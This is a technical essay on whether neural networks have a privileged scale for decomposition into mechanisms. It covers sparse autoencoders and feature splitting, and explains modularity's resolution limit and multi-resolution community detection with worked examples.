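# Is there a privileged granularity for decomposing neural networks into mechanisms?

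## What it means to decompose a network, and what would make one scale privileged

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs. The usual first step is to decompose the network, or break it into parts simple enough to study one at a time. The number of parts often depends on a setting the researcher chooses. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) decomposed one layer of a small language model several times, allowing a different number of parts each time. When 512 parts were allowed, one was active on base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. When 4,096 were allowed, three parts were active on base64: one mostly on letters, one mostly on digits, and one on strings that encode ASCII text. When 16,384 were allowed, there were many more.

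Does the model have one base64 mechanism, three, or many? One of these counts may be right and the others artefacts. They may all be right, just as a city has both districts and streets. Or the question may have no answer until someone says what the count is for. A *mechanism* here means a part of a network, together with what it does, that contributes to the network's behaviour. *Granularity*, or scale, means how fine or coarse the parts of a decomposition are. A network has a *privileged granularity* if the network itself singles out a scale, regardless of the analyst's settings or what the analyst wanted to know.

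### Candidate parts, from coarse to fine

A transformer, the usual kind of language model, reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes a vector of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to later ones, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a block of neurons that processes each token separately. The numbers the network computes as it processes text are called activations, and the numbers that training adjusts, most of them in weight matrices, are called parameters.

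In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) ask how to carve a network "at its joints". They find layers, attention heads and neurons inadequate, though these are the obvious candidates because engineers defined them in advance. Layers seem too coarse, and some representations seem to span several of them.

A different problem with neurons is that one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in the model that Bricken and colleagues studied responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. One in the vision model Inception v1 responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons *polysemantic*. Other neurons seem to detect a single feature, but they may contribute little to the model's predictions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and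 colleagues (2026), cites experiments by Gurnee and colleagues on single neurons that detect French text. Removing one such neuron raised the loss (the prediction error) by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters, and by 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion.

The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property such as "is written in French". Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, where two features share a single number, $h = f_1 - f_2$. Each feature is either 0 or 1 and is independently present with probability $p$. A positive $h$ means that the first feature is present, and a negative $h$ means that the second is. This readout fails only when both are present and cancel out, which happens with probability $p^2$. It recovers a fraction $1 - p/(1-p)$ of each feature's variance,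 or about 99% when $p = 0.01$, while the best linear readout recovers at most 50%. Rare features can therefore share a dimension with little error if the readout is nonlinear.

Neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. Suppose a network stores two features along perpendicular directions, each at 45 degrees to the axes of two neurons. Both neurons then respond to both features, although the features don't overlap. Bricken and colleagues also found polysemantic neurons in models they had trained to activate only one neuron at a time, which rules out superposition. They explain this with a loss calculation for one on-off neuron and four equally likely, mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires on only one feature, the model's prediction is split among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of $\frac{3}{4}\ln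 3 \approx 0.8$. If it fires on two features, the prediction is always split between two tokens, for a lower loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.7$, so training favours the polysemantic neuron.

Attention heads don't correspond to single mechanisms either, since one head can do several jobs and one job can be spread over several heads. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) examines an attention layer of a 67-million-parameter model that contains a "previous token head", a head that mostly attends to the token just before. The paper finds that the computation behind this behaviour is spread across several heads in the layer.

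The remaining candidates don't follow the architecture's boundaries. One is a direction in activation space, which is a fixed pattern across all the neurons in a layer, for example with a large positive weight on neuron 12, a small positive one on neuron 40 and a negative one on neuron 300. A single direction may involve every neuron in the layer, but directions are finer than neurons in the sense that there can be far more of them, each with a narrower meaning.

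Directions describe what the network represents at some point. They don't describe the computation that turns one set of activations into the next, which is the job of the weights and the nonlinearities. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore split each weight matrix into a sum of rank-one pieces:

$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^\top$$

Each piece, a *parameter subcomponent*, takes the dot product of the incoming activations with $V_c$ and outputs $U_c$ scaled by the result. A matrix can have more subcomponents than it has rows or columns, so the method can in principle separate mechanisms that work on features in superposition.

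### How a sparse autoencoder finds directions

The base64 counts came from a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small network that researchers train on the activations of the model they want to study. Its encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a list of numbers, one for each *latent*, or unit of the dictionary:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a latent can be completely off. The decoder then rebuilds the activation vector:

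$$\hat{x} = W_d f(x) + b_d$$

Each column of $W_d$ is a direction, and the reconstruction adds up the directions of the active latents, each scaled by how active its latent is. Training minimises

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

where the first term penalises bad reconstruction and the second penalises latent activity, which pushes most latents to zero on any given input. Some later designs drop the penalty and simply keep the few most active latents. Whether a latent corresponds to a feature that the model really uses is a separate matter, and the two words are worth keeping apart for that reason.

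These formulas don't fix the number of latents. The researcher chooses it, along with $\lambda$, before training. Bricken and colleagues went from 512 latents to 131,072 for the same 512 neurons. As the dictionary grew, they often saw several narrower latents replace one broad latent, as in the base64 case, and they named this *feature splitting*. Anthropic, where they did the work, described the number of latents as a "knob" for varying the resolution at which one sees the model. This number has no natural upper limit. Sharkey and colleagues point out that a dictionary that keeps getting larger and sparser ends up with one latent per data point, and then explains nothing.

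A *transcoder* is built much like an SAE, but its latents stand in for a step of computation rather than a state. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, train a wide, sparsely active layer to predict an MLP's output from its input. As with an SAE, someone has to choose the dictionary size.

### Networks as graphs

Another approach keeps the neurons as they are and looks for groups among them. Treat each neuron as a node and each connection as an edge, weighted by its strength, and the network becomes a graph. A *partition* divides the nodes into groups that do not overlap. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) scores a partition into groups $X_1, \dots, X_k$ by its normalised cut:

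$$\text{n-cut} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{W(X_i, \bar{X}_i)}{\mathrm{vol}(X_i)}$$

The numerator is the total weight of the edges that leave group $i$. The denominator takes the total edge weight attached to each neuron in the group and adds these totals together. Each term is the share of a group's connections that lead out of it, so a low sum across groups means strong ties within groups and weak ties between them. As *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) explains, finding the best partition exactly is NP-hard, so researchers use spectral clustering to solve an easier, relaxed version. Spectral clustering groups the nodes using eigenvectors of a matrix computed from the graph.

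The researcher chooses the number of groups, $k$, before partitioning the neurons. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) uses 12 groups for its main measurements and tries 2, 4, 7 and 10 in an appendix. Getting 12 groups back is therefore no evidence that a network has 12 parts. A partition also puts each neuron in exactly one group, while a neuron can contribute to thousands of directions. If superposition is common, a partition may capture real structure at a coarse scale and still miss every mechanism that shares its neurons with others.

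### Four tests for a privileged scale

The easiest test is to raise the maximum number of parts the method can use and count how many it does use. If that count levels off while the maximum keeps growing, then at least the maximum isn't determining it. The number of base64 latents did not level off over the sizes that Bricken and colleagues tried. Bushnaq and colleagues found that the number of parameter subcomponents in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 while the maximum rose eightfold.

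Two decompositions can have the same number of parts without having the same parts, so it also matters whether the same parts return when the random seed, the data or the settings change. Researchers commonly count two SAE latents as a match if the cosine similarity between their directions exceeds a threshold such as 0.7. Results vary widely. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that SAEs with 131,000 latents that differed only in their seed shared 30% of their features. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, used other models and varied the dictionary size. They found that about 70% of the features in a dictionary of roughly 4,000 had a match in every larger dictionary they tested.

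Parts might also return because the method finds them in anything. A *null model* helps check for this. It is a randomised version of the system that shows how much structure chance alone would produce. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* describes shuffling the weights within each layer of a trained network 50 times and clustering the results. Shuffling preserves the sparsity and distribution of the weights, so any difference in the normalised cut must come from their arrangement. The equivalent for SAEs is to train one on an untrained network. Shi and colleagues cite work by Karvonen and colleagues in which SAEs on a transformer trained on chess games scored 0.85 at reconstructing the board, against 0.01 for SAEs on a randomly initialised transformer of the same design.

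The remaining test is *ablation*, which means removing or zeroing a part of the network to see what changes. Removing a part should damage the behaviour that the analyst credits to it and leave other behaviour intact, and keeping only the relevant parts should preserve that behaviour. Removing all the supposedly irrelevant parts at once is a weak check, because two parts with opposite effects on the output can cancel out, so that removing both changes nothing even though removing either one alone would. Bushnaq and colleagues set a stricter requirement, that the output should be preserved when any combination of the parts marked unimportant is fully or partially removed.

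A decomposition can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, the subcomponents with the steady count did not ablate cleanly when Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the most harmful combination of "unimportant" subcomponents to remove. The divergence between the damaged model's predictions and the original's was 0.8 after 20 steps of search and 25 after 160. They argue, however, that complete robustness to such a search is not desirable.

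Decompositions with different parts can also preserve the same behaviour. Shi and colleagues report that when Braun and colleagues trained SAEs purely to preserve a model's output, different seeds gave different latents. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes the same point in its subtitle, which says that functional behaviour does not guarantee feature reproducibility.

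A successful intervention also doesn't show that a decomposition beats chance. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared fully trained SAEs with controls that had some weights frozen at random starting values or held close to them. Shi and colleagues report that the controls scored 0.73 on a causal editing benchmark, against 0.72 for the fully trained SAEs. That result depends on the benchmark, since an SAE with a frozen decoder did markedly worse than trained ones on the more demanding task of controlling a known circuit with a few edits.

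Consistency between runs can also be misleading. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Alexis D. (2026) fitted SAEs to synthetic data with known features. Every run ended in the same kind of solution, with nearly perfect reconstruction, but the learned directions were typically far from the true ones (median best cosine of 0.5 to 0.7, where 0.95 would have counted as recovery).

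Failures are just as hard to interpret. Makelov and colleagues built a distribution with two underlying features and showed that a random dictionary of 1,000 latents achieves a lower combined reconstruction error and sparsity penalty than the best dictionary of two. A growing number of latents may therefore reflect only the training objective, not the network. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) makes a related point about hierarchies, which dictionary learning "cannot help splitting". Parts that don't recur individually across training runs may also recur as a group. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that latents that vary from seed to seed concentrate in subspaces that are stable across seeds. In that case, whether two runs match depends on the scale at which they are compared.

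### One scale, several, or a continuum

If a network has one privileged scale, then past some setting the number of parts should stop growing and the parts themselves should stop changing. Bricken and colleagues leaned towards this view. They conjectured that an SAE with no limit on dictionary size would return an idealised set of "true features", of which smaller dictionaries would give a blurred summary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) say that such a set of units must be unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). They doubt that SAEs find one.

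A network could instead have several distinct scales. A method would then show several *plateaus*, ranges of settings over which it returns the same or nearly the same decomposition, separated by unstable stretches. Base64 text and base64-encoded ASCII would both be mechanisms, at different levels. The levels need not form a tree, since Bricken and colleagues saw latents both split and merge between one dictionary size and the next. The theory of Peng and colleagues is hard to classify as one scale or several, because it posits a single fixed set of features that contains both broad features and their narrower special cases.

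The last possibility is a continuum, where the parts change gradually with the setting and no range of settings stands out from what a null model would give. The analyst then has to choose a scale, and Leask and colleagues recommend choosing the dictionary size that suits the task unless some other method finds better units. Whether a true decomposition exists at all is partly a philosophical dispute, and Bushnaq and colleagues concede in a footnote that one would first have to accept that such mechanisms exist outside toy networks. The parts could still be real on a continuum, since ablating them could have exactly the predicted effect at every setting even if there were no fact about how many parts the network has.

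## Why maximising modularity misses small groups

The normalised cut requires a researcher to fix the number of groups beforehand. Newman and Girvan's *modularity*, introduced in 2004, scores partitions with any number of groups, so a researcher can search for the highest-scoring partition and then count its groups. Maximising modularity became the most common method of *community detection*, the search for groups of nodes with more links among themselves than chance would produce. A privileged granularity requires the number of groups to come from the graph and not from the researcher, but the number that maximising modularity returns also depends on the formula.

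### What the score measures

For a graph with $L$ links, the modularity of a partition is

$$Q = \sum_s \left[ \frac{l_s}{L} - \left( \frac{d_s}{2L} \right)^2 \right]$$

where the sum runs over the groups. Here $l_s$ is the number of links with both ends in group $s$. The degree of a node is the number of links attached to it, and $d_s$ is the total degree of the group's nodes, so a link inside the group counts twice and a link leading out of it counts once.

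The first term is the share of all links that lie inside the group. The second is the share expected under a null model in which every link is cut in half and the halves are rejoined at random, so that each node keeps its degree but gets random partners. There are $2L$ halves, and $d_s$ of them belong to group $s$. A given end of a link therefore lands in the group with probability $d_s/2L$, and both ends do with probability $(d_s/2L)^2$. A group raises $Q$ if its share of internal links is larger than this. For a weighted graph, such as a graph of neurons, sums of link weights replace the counts of links.

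Putting the whole graph in one group gives $Q = 0$, and no partition scores above 1. Researchers often take a value above 0.3 or 0.4 as a sign of clear groups, but random graphs can also score highly by chance. Good, de Montjoye and Clauset (2009) showed in *The performance of modularity maximization in practical contexts* that the maximum $Q$ also tends to rise with the size of the graph, so they advise against comparing $Q$ between graphs of different sizes.

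### The resolution limit

Suppose that $l_{AB}$ links join two groups, A and B. Merging the groups turns these into internal links, which adds $l_{AB}/L$ to the first term. The expected share rises too, because the square of a sum is larger than the sum of the squares:

$$\left(\frac{d_A + d_B}{2L}\right)^2 - \left(\frac{d_A}{2L}\right)^2 - \left(\frac{d_B}{2L}\right)^2 = \frac{d_A d_B}{2L^2}$$

The merger therefore changes modularity by

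$$\Delta Q = \frac{l_{AB}}{L} - \frac{d_A d_B}{2L^2}$$

This is positive whenever $l_{AB} > d_A d_B / 2L$. The right-hand side is the expected number of links between A and B under the null model, so merging the two groups increases modularity whenever they have more links between them than expected.

In a large graph, the expected number of links between A and B can be less than one. If both groups have total degree $d$, this happens when $d < \sqrt{2L}$, and a single link between them is then enough for merging them to raise the modularity score. Fortunato and Barthélemy described this *resolution limit* in *Resolution limit in community detection*. The links inside A and B affect the comparison only through the groups' total degrees. Even if each group were a clique, with every node linked to every other, the partition with the highest score would still merge the two.

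Groups with few outside links meet the condition when each has fewer than about $\sqrt{L/2}$ internal links. *Quantum Community Detection for Data Analysis* (2026) still lists this threshold among the limitations of modularity methods. Groups with many links between them can merge at much larger sizes. In the extreme case that Fortunato and Barthélemy work out, two groups can merge even when each has almost a quarter of the graph's links.

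### A ring of cliques

Their standard example is a ring of cliques with five nodes each, in which a single link joins each clique to the next. Few graphs have more obvious groups. A clique has 10 internal links and two links to its neighbours, so its degree is 22. With 30 cliques there are 330 links in total, and $\sqrt{2L}$ is about 25.7, which puts the cliques below the limit. The two partitions score as follows:

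$$Q_{\text{single}} = \frac{300}{330} - 30\left(\frac{22}{660}\right)^2 \approx 0.909 - 0.033 = 0.876$$

$$Q_{\text{pairs}} = \frac{315}{330} - 15\left(\frac{44}{660}\right)^2 \approx 0.955 - 0.067 = 0.888$$

The partition into 15 pairs of cliques has higher modularity than the correct partition into 30 separate cliques, so a better search algorithm wouldn't help.

With $n$ cliques, the graph has $11n$ links, and the expected number of links between any two cliques under the null model is $22/n$. Neighbouring cliques always have one link between them. With more than 22 cliques, one link is more than expected, so merging neighbours into pairs gives higher modularity than the true partition. With only 10 cliques, the true partition scores higher, at 0.809 against 0.755 for pairs. The result depends on how many cliques are in the ring, even though each clique and its links to its neighbours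 stay the same.

By a rule that Good and colleagues derive, grouping the cliques in threes gives higher modularity than pairing them once there are more than 66 cliques, and groups of four score higher than groups of three after 132. In a ring of 1,100 cliques, the best of these groupings puts ten cliques in each group, which makes 110 groups. This equals $\sqrt{L}$, where $L$ is the number of links in the ring. Fortunato and Barthélemy explain why by showing that if $L$ links could be arranged into any connected graph, the highest modularity would come from one with about $\sqrt{L}$ equal groups, a number that depends only on $L$ and not on the structure of a particular graph.

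Fortunato (2007), in *Quality functions in community detection*, describes how this affects a growing graph. Two weakly linked cliques at first count as separate groups. Connecting the graph to another one elsewhere raises $L$, and the two cliques then count as one group, although nothing has changed inside them or in their neighbourhood. Similarly, a cluster of neurons could count as one part in a graph of a single layer and as half of a larger part in a graph of the whole network.

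To see whether real networks are affected, Fortunato and Barthélemy maximised modularity on five of them, then again within each group they found.

| Network | Groups at the highest modularity | Groups after splitting each one |
|---|---|---|
| Gene regulation in yeast | 9 | 57 |
| Gene regulation in *E. coli* | 27 | 76 |
| Electronic circuit | 11 | 70 |
| Social network | 10 | 21 |
| Nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* | 4 | 15 |

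All the smaller groups still had more internal links than expected under the null model for the full network, so they were groups by modularity's definition. 15 isn't necessarily the right number for the worm, because the second round ignored links between the original groups and a random graph would also split into pieces with a positive score. But the partition with the highest modularity clearly doesn't consist of the smallest groups that meet this definition.

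The limit isn't inevitable for weighted graphs. Good and colleagues took the ring of cliques, in which each clique has two links of weight 1, and spread the same total weight thinly over links to all the other cliques. The weight between any two cliques then shrinks as the graph grows, in line with the weight expected under the null model, and merging cliques never increases modularity. Graphs of trained neural networks are weighted, and a fully connected layer spreads its weights widely, so we can't assume the limit affects them as badly as it affects the original ring. Pruning small weights would bring them closer to that ring.

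### Many partitions with nearly the same score

Even when the true groups score highest, the margin may be very small. Good and colleagues consider a graph of $k$ groups with few links between them, each with an equal share of the total degree, so that $d = 2L/k$. The merger formula then shows that merging two groups lowers $Q$ by at most $2/k^2$, which is 0.005 for 20 groups.

The number of ways to merge $k$ groups also grows quickly with $k$. If the groups form a chain, one can cut or keep each of the $k-1$ links between neighbours, which gives $2^{k-1}$ partitions, or 524,288 for 20 groups. If every group is linked to every other, one can sort the groups into sets in any way, which gives about 52 trillion partitions for 20 groups. A great many of these partitions score well, though not all, because the losses in modularity from several mergers add up.

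The ring of 30 cliques can be divided into single cliques and neighbouring pairs in about 1.86 million ways, all of which score between 0.876 and 0.888. Two of these partitions tie for the highest score. One pairs the first clique with the second, the third with the fourth and so on, and the other shifts every pair along by one clique. Both have 15 groups, but they have no group in common. Someone who ran the search many times would get 15 groups every time, but not always the same ones.

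In hierarchical graphs, the $Q$ values of competing partitions are even closer. Suppose that one group consists of subgroups $a$ and $b$, and another of $c$ and $d$. If the subgroups have similar degrees, regrouping them as $\{a, c\}$ and $\{b, d\}$ changes $Q$ mainly through the difference in how many links fall within groups. That difference is tiny low in a hierarchy, where subgroups have few links. The problem is therefore worst for graphs with a lot of modular structure, which are the ones people most want to partition.

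These near-ties matter more because the rival partitions can disagree about the largest groups, not just a few small ones. Good and colleagues sampled many high-scoring partitions of the 482-node metabolic network of the bacterium *Treponema pallidum* and measured the average distance between them. When they kept only the nine largest groups in each partition and lumped the rest together, the average distance fell by just 0.05%. It didn't fall below half its original value until they kept only the two largest groups.

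So two runs can disagree even when the graph has clear groups, since they may have found different combinations of the same building blocks. Agreement between runs is also weaker evidence than it seems. On the metabolic network, a fast and popular algorithm called Louvain gave partitions whose average group density varied less than half as much as in partitions from a slower method that searches more widely. Louvain's runs resembled each other partly because it explored less. Greedy and spectral algorithms that return the same partition every time show none of the alternatives, and Good and colleagues advise particular caution with them.

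In *Heuristic Modularity Maximization Algorithms for Community Detection Rarely Return an Optimal Partition*, Aref, Mostajabdaveh and Chheda (2023) object that much of this confusion comes from failing to find the maximum. They computed the exact maximum for 80 small graphs and found that 89% had a single optimal partition. The eight usual algorithms found an optimal partition for only 19.4% of the graphs on average, and their suboptimal partitions were often much less similar to the optimum than their scores suggested. On this view, researchers should use exact methods, or approximate ones with a guarantee.

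That would make results reproducible, but I doubt it would make them more meaningful, because the highest score can be almost identical to the next. In one of the 80 graphs, which links a Facebook user's friends to each other, the best partition has 28 groups and scores 0.7157714, while another has 13 groups and scores 0.7157709. In the graph of bordering US states, two partitions tie exactly, and one combines five of the other's groups into one. Exact search also becomes impractical on graphs much bigger than these 80, the largest of which has 2,812 links.

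Tiny margins also make the top-scoring partition sensitive to rounding. Morea (2026), in *Constrained Enumeration Reveals Hidden Optima and Precision-Dependent Degeneracy in Modularity-Based Community Detection*, studied a network of European research collaborations in which the top scores differed by about 0.00001. Many partitions tied for first place when link weights were rounded to two decimals, and some of the ties broke when a third decimal was kept. The high-scoring partitions also differed in their number of groups. Morea recommends reporting all the top partitions, along with the core of nodes that stay together in nearly all of them. A review of modularity in brain research, *Modularity maximization as a flexible and generic framework* (2021), likewise holds that "no single estimate should be treated as privileged".

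### Objectives without the limit

The resolution limit comes from the objective, not the graph, since other objectives recover the cliques or blocks that modularity merges. One such objective is *in-block nestedness*. A block of nodes is nested if the neighbours of its less connected nodes are also neighbours of its better connected ones. The score counts the neighbours that two nodes in the same block share, subtracts the number expected by chance, and divides by the size of the block minus one, which penalises large blocks. Mariani, Palazzi and colleagues (2020), in *Absence of a resolution limit in in-block nestedness*, analysed a ring of nested blocks joined by single links. As the ring grows, the score for merged pairs approaches half the score for the true blocks, so enlarging the ring never makes merging the higher-scoring choice.

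The proof covers only that ring. In simulations with up to 200 blocks and more links between them, the true blocks kept scoring highest until they were barely communities in the ordinary sense. Mariani and colleagues caution that the score could still have other biases, for example towards blocks of a certain density. The score is also based on a particular pattern inside each block, which a mechanism in a neural network need not have.

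Another objective, *surprise*, measures how unlikely a random graph is to have so many links inside the groups. Traag, Aldecoa and Delvenne (2015), in *Detecting communities using asymptotical surprise*, calculated how many cliques a ring can have before merging them raises the score. The number grows with the square of the clique size for modularity but exponentially for surprise, so surprise's limit hardly matters in practice. However, when Traag and colleagues built graphs with two large groups, maximising surprise broke the groups into pieces that reflected only random fluctuations, while modularity stayed closer to the two groups. Modularity tends to give too few groups and surprise too many, and it is hard to tell which error has occurred without knowing the correct grouping.

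Under one strict definition, an objective has no resolution limit if any selection of groups from a graph's best partition is still the best partition once everything else is deleted. *From Leiden to Pleasure Island* (2025) explains that, for the ring, a method meeting this definition that merges two cliques in a large graph must also merge them in any smaller piece that contains both. *Narrow scope for resolution-limit-free community detection* (2011) proves that an objective meets the definition if its reward for a link and its penalty for a missing one don't depend on the rest of the graph, and finds that few other objectives do. Objectives that meet the definition usually need a constant, the resolution parameter, so the analyst's choice of its value influences the scale of the groups even though the graph's size no longer does.

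### Scoring a whole decomposition with one number

Fortunato traces the problem to the step from scoring one group to scoring a whole partition. Modularity adds up the groups' scores, but one could also average them. Whether one adds or averages matters little when two partitions have the same number of groups, because one can turn either into the other by moving nodes between groups and checking whether each move helps. When the numbers of groups differ, the choice helps determine which partition scores higher.

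The rule for combining group scores can greatly change the preferred number of groups, even with the same graph and the same test for a single group. On the ring of 1,100 cliques, adding the scores favours 110 groups, while averaging them favours two. Both numbers are far below 1,100. Fortunato shows that the ideal number under averaging is two for a graph of any size.

The same caution applies to any method that chooses a decomposition by optimising one total over all its parts. Even if the optimum has a definite number of parts and repeated runs return it, that number depends on how the objective weighs more parts against better ones. The SAE loss is such a total, as is a description-length objective for parameter decomposition that has a similar size effect. Neither uses modularity's null model, so the $\sqrt{2L}$ threshold doesn't apply to either. Each objective has to be checked separately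 for a built-in scale of its own, ideally on artificial networks whose parts are known.

*A Survey of Community Detection from an Operations Research Perspective* (2026) treats the resolution limit and the near-ties as reasons to interpret modularity cautiously rather than abandon it. Fortunato and Barthélemy suggest using such scores only to compare partitions with the same number of groups. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* does something close to this when it compares trained and shuffled networks, each divided into 12 groups.

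One way to test a claim about the number of groups is to add or remove components unrelated to a group and see whether the method still returns that group. If adding cliques to the far side of the ring makes two cliques merge, their merger is no evidence about the scale of the mechanisms inside them.

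## Searching for groups at many resolutions

Some systems have a natural scale that doesn't depend on any score for partitions. In his 1962 essay *The Architecture of Complexity*, Herbert Simon imagined a building with well-insulated rooms, each split into cubicles by thin dividers. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, the cubicles within a room even out in hours, but the rooms take days to even out with each other. Simon called such a system *nearly decomposable*, meaning that interactions are strong inside its parts and weak, though not negligible, between them. The gap between hours and days makes rooms a natural unit, because each room behaves almost as if it were alone over a few hours, and only its average temperature matters to the others over days.

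The ring of 30 five-node cliques has the same property. Suppose that a walker on the ring jumps about once per unit of time, each time along a randomly chosen link, and that each clique's two ring links attach to different nodes. Any uncertainty about where the walker started is then a combination of 149 independent patterns of differences between the 150 nodes, and each pattern fades at a fixed rate. The 120 patterns of differences inside cliques fade within about one time unit, while the 29 patterns of differences between cliques take between 7 and 700 units. No pattern takes between 1 and 7 units to fade, and 29 is the number of slow patterns one would expect from 30 parts.

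The way a process on a graph unfolds over time can therefore reveal the graph's groups. In *Analysis of the structure of complex networks at different resolution levels*, Arenas, Fernández and Gómez simulated oscillators that pull their neighbours into step. The oscillators synchronised in stages, forming temporary clusters that matched groups also found from the graph's links. But few real graphs have a gap as clean as the ring's, so researchers usually vary the scale and look for values over which the partition stays the same.

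### Four ways to vary the scale

The most common way is to add a *resolution parameter*, $\gamma$, to modularity. Reichardt and Bornholdt, in *Statistical Mechanics of Community Detection*, multiply the expected share of links by it:

$$Q(\gamma) = \sum_s \left[ \frac{l_s}{L} - \gamma \left( \frac{d_s}{2L} \right)^2 \right]$$

Merging groups A and B now raises the score only if $l_{AB} > \gamma\, d_A d_B / 2L$, so a larger $\gamma$ gives smaller groups. Ordinary modularity sets $\gamma = 1$, which *Community detection in network neuroscience* (Betzel, 2020) calls "not privileged or special". Kumpula, Saramäki and colleagues know of no principle for choosing $\gamma$ in advance (*Limited resolution in complex network community detection with Potts model approach*).

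Reichardt and Bornholdt built a graph of four groups, each made of four subgroups. They recovered the four groups at $\gamma = 1$ and the 16 subgroups at $\gamma = 2.2$. Groups found at different resolutions don't have to nest like this. In another of their graphs, two large groups each contained a dense core, and the cores had many links to each other. The best partition at $\gamma = 0.5$ was the two large groups, but at $\gamma = 1$ it put the two cores together in a third group.

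Arenas and colleagues keep the modularity formula but change the graph by linking every node to itself with weight $r$. A larger $r$ raises the expected weight between any two groups without changing the actual weight, so it also gives smaller groups. A negative $r$ gives larger ones.

The *constant Potts model*, introduced in *Narrow scope for resolution-limit-free community detection*, drops the null model. Its score is

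$$\sum_s \left[ l_s - \gamma\, \frac{n_s(n_s-1)}{2} \right]$$

where $n_s$ is the number of nodes in group $s$ and the fraction counts the pairs of nodes in it. Two groups merge if the share of possible links between them that exist is above $\gamma$. Here $\gamma$ is a density, and its meaning doesn't depend on the size of the graph.

*Markov stability* uses the random walker, and the duration of the walk, $t$, sets the scale. A partition scores well if the walker tends to be in the same group at the start and at time $t$:

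$$R(t) = \sum_s \left[ P(\text{in } s \text{ at time } 0 \text{ and at time } t) - P(\text{in } s)^2 \right]$$

The second term is the probability of finding the walker in $s$ at two unrelated moments. Arnaudon, Schindler and colleagues (2023), in *PyGenStability*, write the same score as

$$R(t) = \mathrm{Tr}\left[ H^\top \left( \Pi e^{-t\mathcal{L}} - \pi\pi^\top \right) H \right]$$

where $H$ records which node is in which group, $\pi$ lists the long-run probability of finding the walker at each node, and $\Pi$ has those probabilities on its diagonal. The matrix $\mathcal{L}$ is the identity minus the walker's jump probabilities. A short walk stays within small groups, and a long one has time to explore large groups.

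Markov stability is closely related to modularity. For small $t$, $e^{-t\mathcal{L}}$ is approximately $I - t\mathcal{L}$, so $R(t) \approx 1 - t + t\,Q(1/t)$. Choosing a short walk of duration $t$ is therefore approximately the same as choosing $\gamma = 1/t$.

### How to read a plateau

In the ring of 30 cliques, each clique has a total degree of 22, so $2L = 660$. Neighbouring cliques merge if $\gamma$ is below $660/22^2 \approx 1.36$ and stay separate above that value.

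If $\gamma$ keeps rising, the cliques eventually break up. The first nodes to leave are those with a ring link. Such a node has degree 5 and four links to the other nodes in its clique, whose degrees sum to 17. It leaves when $4 < \gamma \times 5 \times 17 / 660$, or when $\gamma$ is above 31.1. (If one node carried both of its clique's ring links, it would leave at 27.5.) By $\gamma = 41.3$, every node is in its own group. The correct partition therefore has the highest score for $\gamma$ between 1.36 and 31.1, a 23-fold range.

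The other methods give similar plateaus:

| Method | Cliques separate at | Cliques start to break up at | Upper end ÷ lower end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution parameter $\gamma$ | 1.36 | 31.1 | 23 |
| Self-loop weight $r$ | 1.6 | 145 | 25 |
| Constant Potts model | 0.04 | 1 | 25 |

The ratio for $r$ is between the average node degrees at the two ends, with self-loops included. Arenas and colleagues measure distance between scales this way.

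With $n$ cliques in the ring, the plateau for $\gamma$ runs from $n/22$ to about $1.04n$. Adding cliques raises both ends of the plateau but leaves their ratio unchanged. Ordinary modularity fails beyond 22 cliques because it fixes $\gamma$ at 1, which is then below the plateau. The plateau of the constant Potts model does not move as cliques are added.

There are also plateaus below 1.36. Pairs of cliques score highest between 0.45 and 1.36, a factor of 3, and groups of three between 0.23 and 0.45, a factor of 2. The ranges keep narrowing as the groups get larger. The number of groups stays at 15 from 0.45 to 1.36, but the two ways of pairing the cliques tie for the highest score throughout that range, so one has to compare the groups' members as well as count the groups.

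Arnaudon and colleagues automate this comparison in their software package, PyGenStability. By default, it runs the search 100 times at each of 20 scales, from different starting points. It then measures the distance between the resulting partitions with the normalised variation of information, which is 0 for identical partitions, 1 for unrelated ones and 0.41 for the two pairings of cliques. The package looks for scales at which repeated runs agree and the best partition also resembles those at neighbouring scales.

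They tested it on an artificial graph of 270 nodes with three planted levels of 27, 9 and 3 groups, and it recovered all three. The method can therefore find several scales in one graph when they exist, but this is a single easy example. The user must still choose settings, such as the range of scales to search and how much to smooth the curve before looking for dips.

The length of a plateau also depends on the axis. On a logarithmic axis, the correct partition of the ring takes up 38% of the range between one big group and 150 single nodes. On a linear axis it takes up 72%, and the plateau for pairs shrinks from 14% to 2%. A logarithmic axis is more natural for comparing scales, but it is still a choice, and the longest plateau on one axis may not be the longest on another.

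### When groups differ greatly in size

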